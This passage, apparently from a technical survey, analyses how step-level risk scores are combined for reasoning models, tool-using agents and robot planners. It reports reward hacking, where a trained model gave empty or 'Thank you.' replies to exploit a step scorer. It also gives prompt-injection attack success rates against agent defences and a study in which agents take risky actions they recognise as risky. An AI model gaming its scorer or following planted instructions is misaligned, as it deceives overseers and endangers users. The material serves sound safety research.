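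The 2026 theorem covers only discounted totals, so it doesn't establish which measures work for the worst step. Of the three measures it allows, the highest and lowest possible values still give exact recursions in a known model, but the expectation doesn't. The extremes work because the highest possible value of max(l, X) is the larger of l and the highest possible X, and likewise for the lowest.

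Nesting gives a consistent recursion for the worst step too, but its errors can be more dangerous. Suppose two independent steps each have a loss of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. These are the CVaRs at level 0.15:

| Score | Nested | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 13.3 | 10.7 |
| Worst step | 8.9 | 10 |

Nesting overstates the risk of the total but understates the risk of the worst step, because it replaces the second step's possible loss of 10 with an average of 6.7 before taking the maximum. Nested VaR can be much further off. For independent steps, it limits each step only separately, which is far weaker than limiting the whole plan.

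## Language-model agents: scoring steps and combining the scores

All the methods described so far need a loss for each step, which developers of language-model agents get from human ratings, fixed rules or another model. Most current systems add these losses up. The clearest case for using the worst step instead comes from training models to reason.

### Reasoning chains and their weakest step

A *process reward model* is a neural network that scores each step of a written solution, such as a proof. Developers use these networks to pick the best of many solutions, typically by comparing each solution's lowest-scoring step. But when they use the scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning, the standard algorithms add them up. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies this mismatch as the main cause of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well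 without doing the task, in such training.

In one nine-step answer from training, the first three steps only plan the solution, and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. The losses in the table are the scores with their signs changed.

| Step | Loss | Sum of this and later losses | Charge under the worst-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | −0.97 | −2.54 | 0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | −0.75 | −1.57 | 0.70 |
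| 3 (planning) | −0.99 | −0.82 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 0.70 |
| 6 | −0.70 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 1.24 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

Training makes steps with low totals more likely. Using the sum therefore makes the three planning steps more likely and all six steps that do the work less likely, even the good ones. A model trained this way learns to plan and then stop. The drone example had the same problem, because every extra leg that stayed clear of the obstacles lowered the total.

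Cheng and colleagues' worst-step rule assigns the largest loss to the step that caused it and to every earlier step, since those steps led up to it. Later steps can't change the maximum, so the rule assigns them 0. To avoid rewriting existing training code, the researchers multiply each loss l by a weight proportional to e^(l/T) and then add the results as usual. The weights add up to 1, and as T approaches 0, only the worst step keeps its loss. The experiments used T = 0.1.

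The rule can go wrong when every step has a negative loss. Suppose the first step has a loss of −0.5, and the second could have a loss of −0.9 or −0.4. With −0.9, the first step remains the worst, so the second has a charge of 0. With −0.4, the second step becomes the worst and has a charge of −0.4. Because −0.4 is the lower charge, training favours the worse step. Nägele and colleagues charge each step only for raising the running maximum, which gives charges of 0 and 0.1 and ranks the two options correctly. The experiments don't show how often this matters.

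The table gives average scores on five sets of competition-level maths problems for one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed | about 30 |
| Correctness of the final answer | 48.3 |
| Step scores, worst-step rule | 49.3 |
| Worst-step rule, plus known answers for 10% of problems | 53.3 |

Training on sums collapsed after 25 updates. The worst-step rule needed about 30% as many updates as training on final answers to reach the same accuracy. Its final advantage is doubtful, because the five scores behind the published 49.3 average 48.3. The mixed method did best on all three base models, but on the model discussed here, 4.5 points of its 5-point lead over training on final answers come from a single 40-problem test.

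Using the maximum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. When trained without any known answers, the model began to exploit the scorer after 270 updates, giving replies such as "Thank you." or empty replies. The scorer gave these high scores because it rates each step without access to later steps. No way of combining step scores can correct this, because a reply with no reasoning has no bad step.

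### Checking the next step against a shared budget

The system in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds up step costs while an agent is working. The paper mainly addresses *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent. A direct injection is in the user's request, and an indirect one is in material that a tool returns, such as a web page. The total cost budget is 20, and the system checks each proposed action as follows.

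1. Sample 200 possible outputs of the action and give each one a cost.
2. Average the worst 5% of these costs, with slightly more weight on the highest.
3. Subtract the costs of all earlier steps from the budget. If the tail average is no higher than what remains, run the action and add its actual cost to the total.
4. Otherwise, reject the action and ask the agent for another. If three retries fail, stop with a safe reply.

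The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on a benchmark called Agent Security Bench.

| Model | Direct, no defence | Direct, with the check | Indirect, no defence | Indirect, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 87.75 | 43.50 | 45.50 | 13.95 |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.50 | 48.35 | 23.75 | 17.05 |
| GPT-4o | 55.50 | 40.35 | 62.00 | 45.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.80 | 48.40 | 63.15 | 42.25 |

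Average performance without an attack hardly changed (61.8% before and 63.6% after), so the check doesn't work just by blocking everything. But at least 40% of direct attacks still succeeded on every model in the table, which is too many for an operator to rely on the check alone.

Replacing the tail average with an ordinary average raised the success of direct attacks on Llama3-70B from 43.50% to 69.75%, which supports using the tail average. The paper also reports that removing the weights within the worst 5% raised the success of direct attacks on GPT-4o from 40.35% to 67.50%. This is harder to believe, because the largest weight is only about 5% higher than the smallest, so removing the weights should change very little. Either the comparison changed something else as well, or results vary a lot between runs.

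Pan and colleagues want to keep the tail risk of the whole workflow within the budget, but checking only the next step doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each step has a loss of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, the tail is the worst 10% of outcomes, and the budget is 0.6. The worst 10% of a step's outcomes average 0.5, so every step passes as long as no loss has occurred. Over 20 steps, the chance of a loss is 64%. The agent stops after the first loss, but the total is already 1, so the worst 10% of workflows average 1, which is over the budget. Without the stopping rule, they would average about 2.9.

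The agent can take the same risk repeatedly without shrinking its budget, because the budget shrinks only when a cost occurs. If the worst 5% of a step's outcomes average no more than the remaining budget, that step has a less than 5% chance of exceeding it. This limit applies to each step separately, so over 20 steps the chance of exceeding the budget at least once could still approach 64%.

A valid alternative is to deduct each step's tail average from the budget whether or not a cost occurs, because the CVaR of a sum is never higher than the sum of the CVaRs. In the example, this would allow only one step, and twenty steps would need a budget of 10 although their true tail average is 2.9. Tracking the accumulated loss in a full recursion would be exact, but it requires a model of the later steps, which an agent on an open-ended task rarely has.

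Summing also penalises long tasks. Under the system's fixed rules, a low-risk, read-only tool call scores 0.4 before a second language model adjusts the score. Fifty such calls would use up the budget even if none of them could do any harm, whereas a worst-step limit would let the agent continue.

### Fixed risk tiers for tools

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives each tool a fixed risk rating instead of scoring every call. Tools that only read are rated 0, tools that make reversible changes are rated 1, and tools that take irreversible actions, take actions visible to outsiders or transfer money are rated 4. A plan's score is its number of steps plus λ times the sum of its risks. This is an ordinary sum, so a shortest-path search can minimise it.

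The gap between 1 and 4 is meant to stop the planner from choosing one irreversible action over a short chain of reversible ones. With the default λ of 2, each reversible change adds 3 to the score and an irreversible action adds 9. Two reversible changes therefore beat one irreversible action, three tie with it, and four lose. Under the worst-step score, the reversible chain would win at any length.

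The system also hides each risky tool from the agent until a trusted source has confirmed that the action is authorised. For example, an email agent can't see the tool for sending messages until a trusted source has confirmed the recipient. Iyer and Babu tested this with a simulated agent that obeyed any planted instruction it could. Every attack succeeded when the agent could see all the tools, 25% succeeded when it could see only the tools needed next, and none succeeded with the authorisation rule. The rule also cut the success rate from 25% to 0 on each of seven commercial and open language models.

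This is due to the authorisation rule, since attacks failed at every value of λ tested. The rule protects the agent only if attackers can't forge a confirmation. Even then, an attacker can misuse a tool after someone has legitimately authorised it.

Iyer and Babu acknowledge that fixed ratings miss risks that arise from a sequence of steps. For example, reading a private file and searching the web might both be rated 0, but an agent that reads the file and then searches could put private data into the query. The sum and the maximum of the ratings are both 0, so a different combining rule wouldn't help. The planner would have to record in the state that the agent has read private data, and give the search a higher loss from then on.

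### Failure probability times consequence

Ratings for individual calls can take the situation into account. *CASEL*, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), multiplies the estimated probability that a tool call is wrong by the estimated harm if it is. It calibrates the probabilities using past outcomes, so that about 20% of calls with an estimate of 20% turn out to be wrong. It then handles the call in the way that minimizes the sum of the remaining expected harm and the cost of checking.

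In the simulation, 42% of failures remain after a verification step, 15% after a trial run in a sandbox, and 4% after human approval. The table uses the paper's basic cost settings for three invented calls, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. For each call, the system chooses the option with the lowest total in that row.

| Call | Harm if wrong | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Human approval |
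|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only search | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.024 | not available | not available |
| Reversible edit | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.048 | not available |
| Irreversible payment | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.096 | not available | 0.061 |

The agent would run the search directly, try the edit in a sandbox, and ask a person about the payment. A system that used only the 20% figure would handle all three steps the same way.

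Each simulated task had 20 actions. In the next table, all the methods with checks used the same amount of computation. A severe failure is a failed action with a harm of at least 0.45.

| Method | Tasks with a severe failure | Mean total harm | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0.428 | 0% |
| Rank by failure probability | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Rank by harm if wrong | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
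| Rank by the product | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a task budget | 11.82% | 0.167 | 4.3% |

The first column of results is an outage probability, and the second is an expected sum. Ranking by harm is best for avoiding any severe failure, while ranking by the product is best for reducing total harm. CASEL comes close to the product ranking on both measures and sends about 30% fewer actions to a person. These results depend on the assumed effectiveness of the checks, which the researchers haven't measured on real agents.

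A budget for the whole task made CASEL worse, while Pan and colleagues found that removing their budget caused the largest loss of safety. In Pan and colleagues' system, the budget is the only reason to reject an action, so removing it turns off the defence. CASEL already decides how to handle each action individually, so the budget only forces extra checks on harmless actions late in a task, after earlier actions have used it up. Neither experiment shows whether a shared budget is better than an equally strict limit on each step.

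CASEL's budget also shows why a calibrated estimate isn't a safe upper bound. Expected harm is guaranteed to stay within the budget only if the estimate is never below the true risk. A calibrated estimate is right on average, so it is often too low for a particular step. In the simulation, it was too low for 54% of the actions the system ran directly.

### How much to tell the planner

A learned model can give the planner a probability for each step or just recommend a plan. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (Iqbal and Kumar, 2026) compared these options for simulated four-legged robots (Go2) and humanoids (H1) with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. Each mission offered three routes, and the robot could also decline the mission.

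One model recommended a route directly. A second predicted whether each route was feasible and how long it would take. A third predicted the chance of success on each type of terrain, and the planner multiplied these chances along the route, as in the outage calculation for independent steps. All three learned from the same data and from two fairly safe trials by the damaged robot.

The researchers counted a route as feasible if its measured chance of success was at least 70%. They calibrated each planner to choose an infeasible route on at most 5% or 2% of missions on average. Each cell below gives the percentage of missions on which the planner chose an infeasible route, then the percentage it declined.

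| Robot and limit | Recommended route | Predictions for routes | Predictions for terrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, 5% | 3.5 / 31.8 | 2.8 / 7.1 | 2.8 / 7.7 |
| Go2, 2% | 0.7 / 60.7 | 0.5 / 10.6 | 0.6 / 11.7 |
| H1, 5% | 4.5 / 56.6 | 4.5 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 36.4 |
| H1, 2% | 1.2 / 81.8 | 0.9 / 71.5 | 1.0 / 59.9 |

The difference is mostly in the declined missions. When the limit tightens, a planner with predictions for all the routes can switch to a safer one, while a planner with only a recommendation must follow it or decline.

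Training the recommending model with a penalty for infeasible routes recovered much of the difference, but the best penalty for the Go2 rose from 0.3 to 10 as the risk limit fell from 10% to 2%. Because the best penalty depends on the risk limit, Ono and colleagues' landing planner searches for it. A model given the risk limit as an input might learn to switch routes itself, but Iqbal and Kumar did not test one.

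The 5% limit applies to infeasible choices, not to falls. The total includes declined missions, so about 6.4% of the missions that the H1 accepted with terrain predictions had an infeasible route. The feasibility labels are rough because they come from two trials per terrain and starting position. If a detour crosses six terrains and the true success rate on each is 90%, the robot has a 53% chance of completing it. That detour would still pass all twelve trials 28% of the time and be labeled feasible. The study combined results from separate terrains and never had a robot walk a whole route, so it may have missed problems that carry over from one terrain to the next.

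### Errors in the scores

These scores come from different sources. Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer on human judgements of individual reasoning steps, and Pan and colleagues combined fixed rules with a second language model's assessment. Iyer and Babu had two people rate each tool and used the higher rating when they disagreed. Robots can get scores from trial runs. None of these sources is exact. For example, Cheng and colleagues' scorer set a record on a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, but its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was only 57.5 out of 100.

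As with the noisy judge earlier, random errors distort a maximum more than a mean, which favours shorter plans. Suppose every step in a plan has a true loss of 0, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Steps | Standard deviation of the mean score | Average of the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.51 |

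With more steps, the errors in the scores cancel out in the mean, but the highest score is more likely to be a large overestimate. Scoring each step four times and averaging would halve these figures if the four errors were independent, but the same model may repeat the same mistake each time.

Missed risks have a similar effect. If nine steps have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, the mean is 1.9 and the maximum is 10. If the scorer wrongly gives the dangerous step a loss of 1, the mean falls by 0.9 and the maximum by 9. But this doesn't make sums safer, because adding losses also adds their errors. If no score is off by more than 1, the maximum is off by at most 1, while the sum of 20 scores can be off by 20.

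Errors that affect all scores alike can leave the ranking of plans unchanged but still make a limit on risk unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues halved CASEL's estimates of failure probability, the share of tasks with a severe failure rose from 7.02% to 16.6%, because the system rated many checks as not worthwhile. Halving the estimates of harm raised the share to 18.8%.

Pan and colleagues altered 10% of their scores at random, which mostly harmed ordinary work. Performance without an attack fell from 63.63% to 59.37%, while attack success rose only from 45.15% to 45.61%. They also report a false-positive rate of 36.68% and a false-negative rate of 3.93%, but these match the share of ordinary tasks that failed and the share of attacks that succeeded in another of their tests, so they don't measure the scorer's own errors. By the same measure, an agent with no defence has a false-positive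 rate of 43.26%, although it never flags anything.

Even an agent that can recognise a risk may not avoid it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models three tests based on 328 risky situations. When the researchers described the situation and the action in general terms, every model classified the action as risky at least 98% of the time. When the models read the record of an agent's actions, they recognised the risk in 78.2% of cases on average. When they had to continue the task themselves, they acted safely in only 13.3%.

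The first two tests contained only risky cases, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. The third overstates how often agents take risks, because the researchers selected situations in which an agent had already done something risky. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones may do better, although more capable models in the study did not have a smaller gap between recognising risks and avoiding them.

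The gap is a reason to separate the scorer from the agent. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model review each proposed action, after converting the record into a general description. Across eight models, the average share of safe runs rose from 14% to 69%, compared with 45% when they only added safety instructions to the agent's prompt. Another language model judged which runs were safe, so these figures also contain scoring errors.
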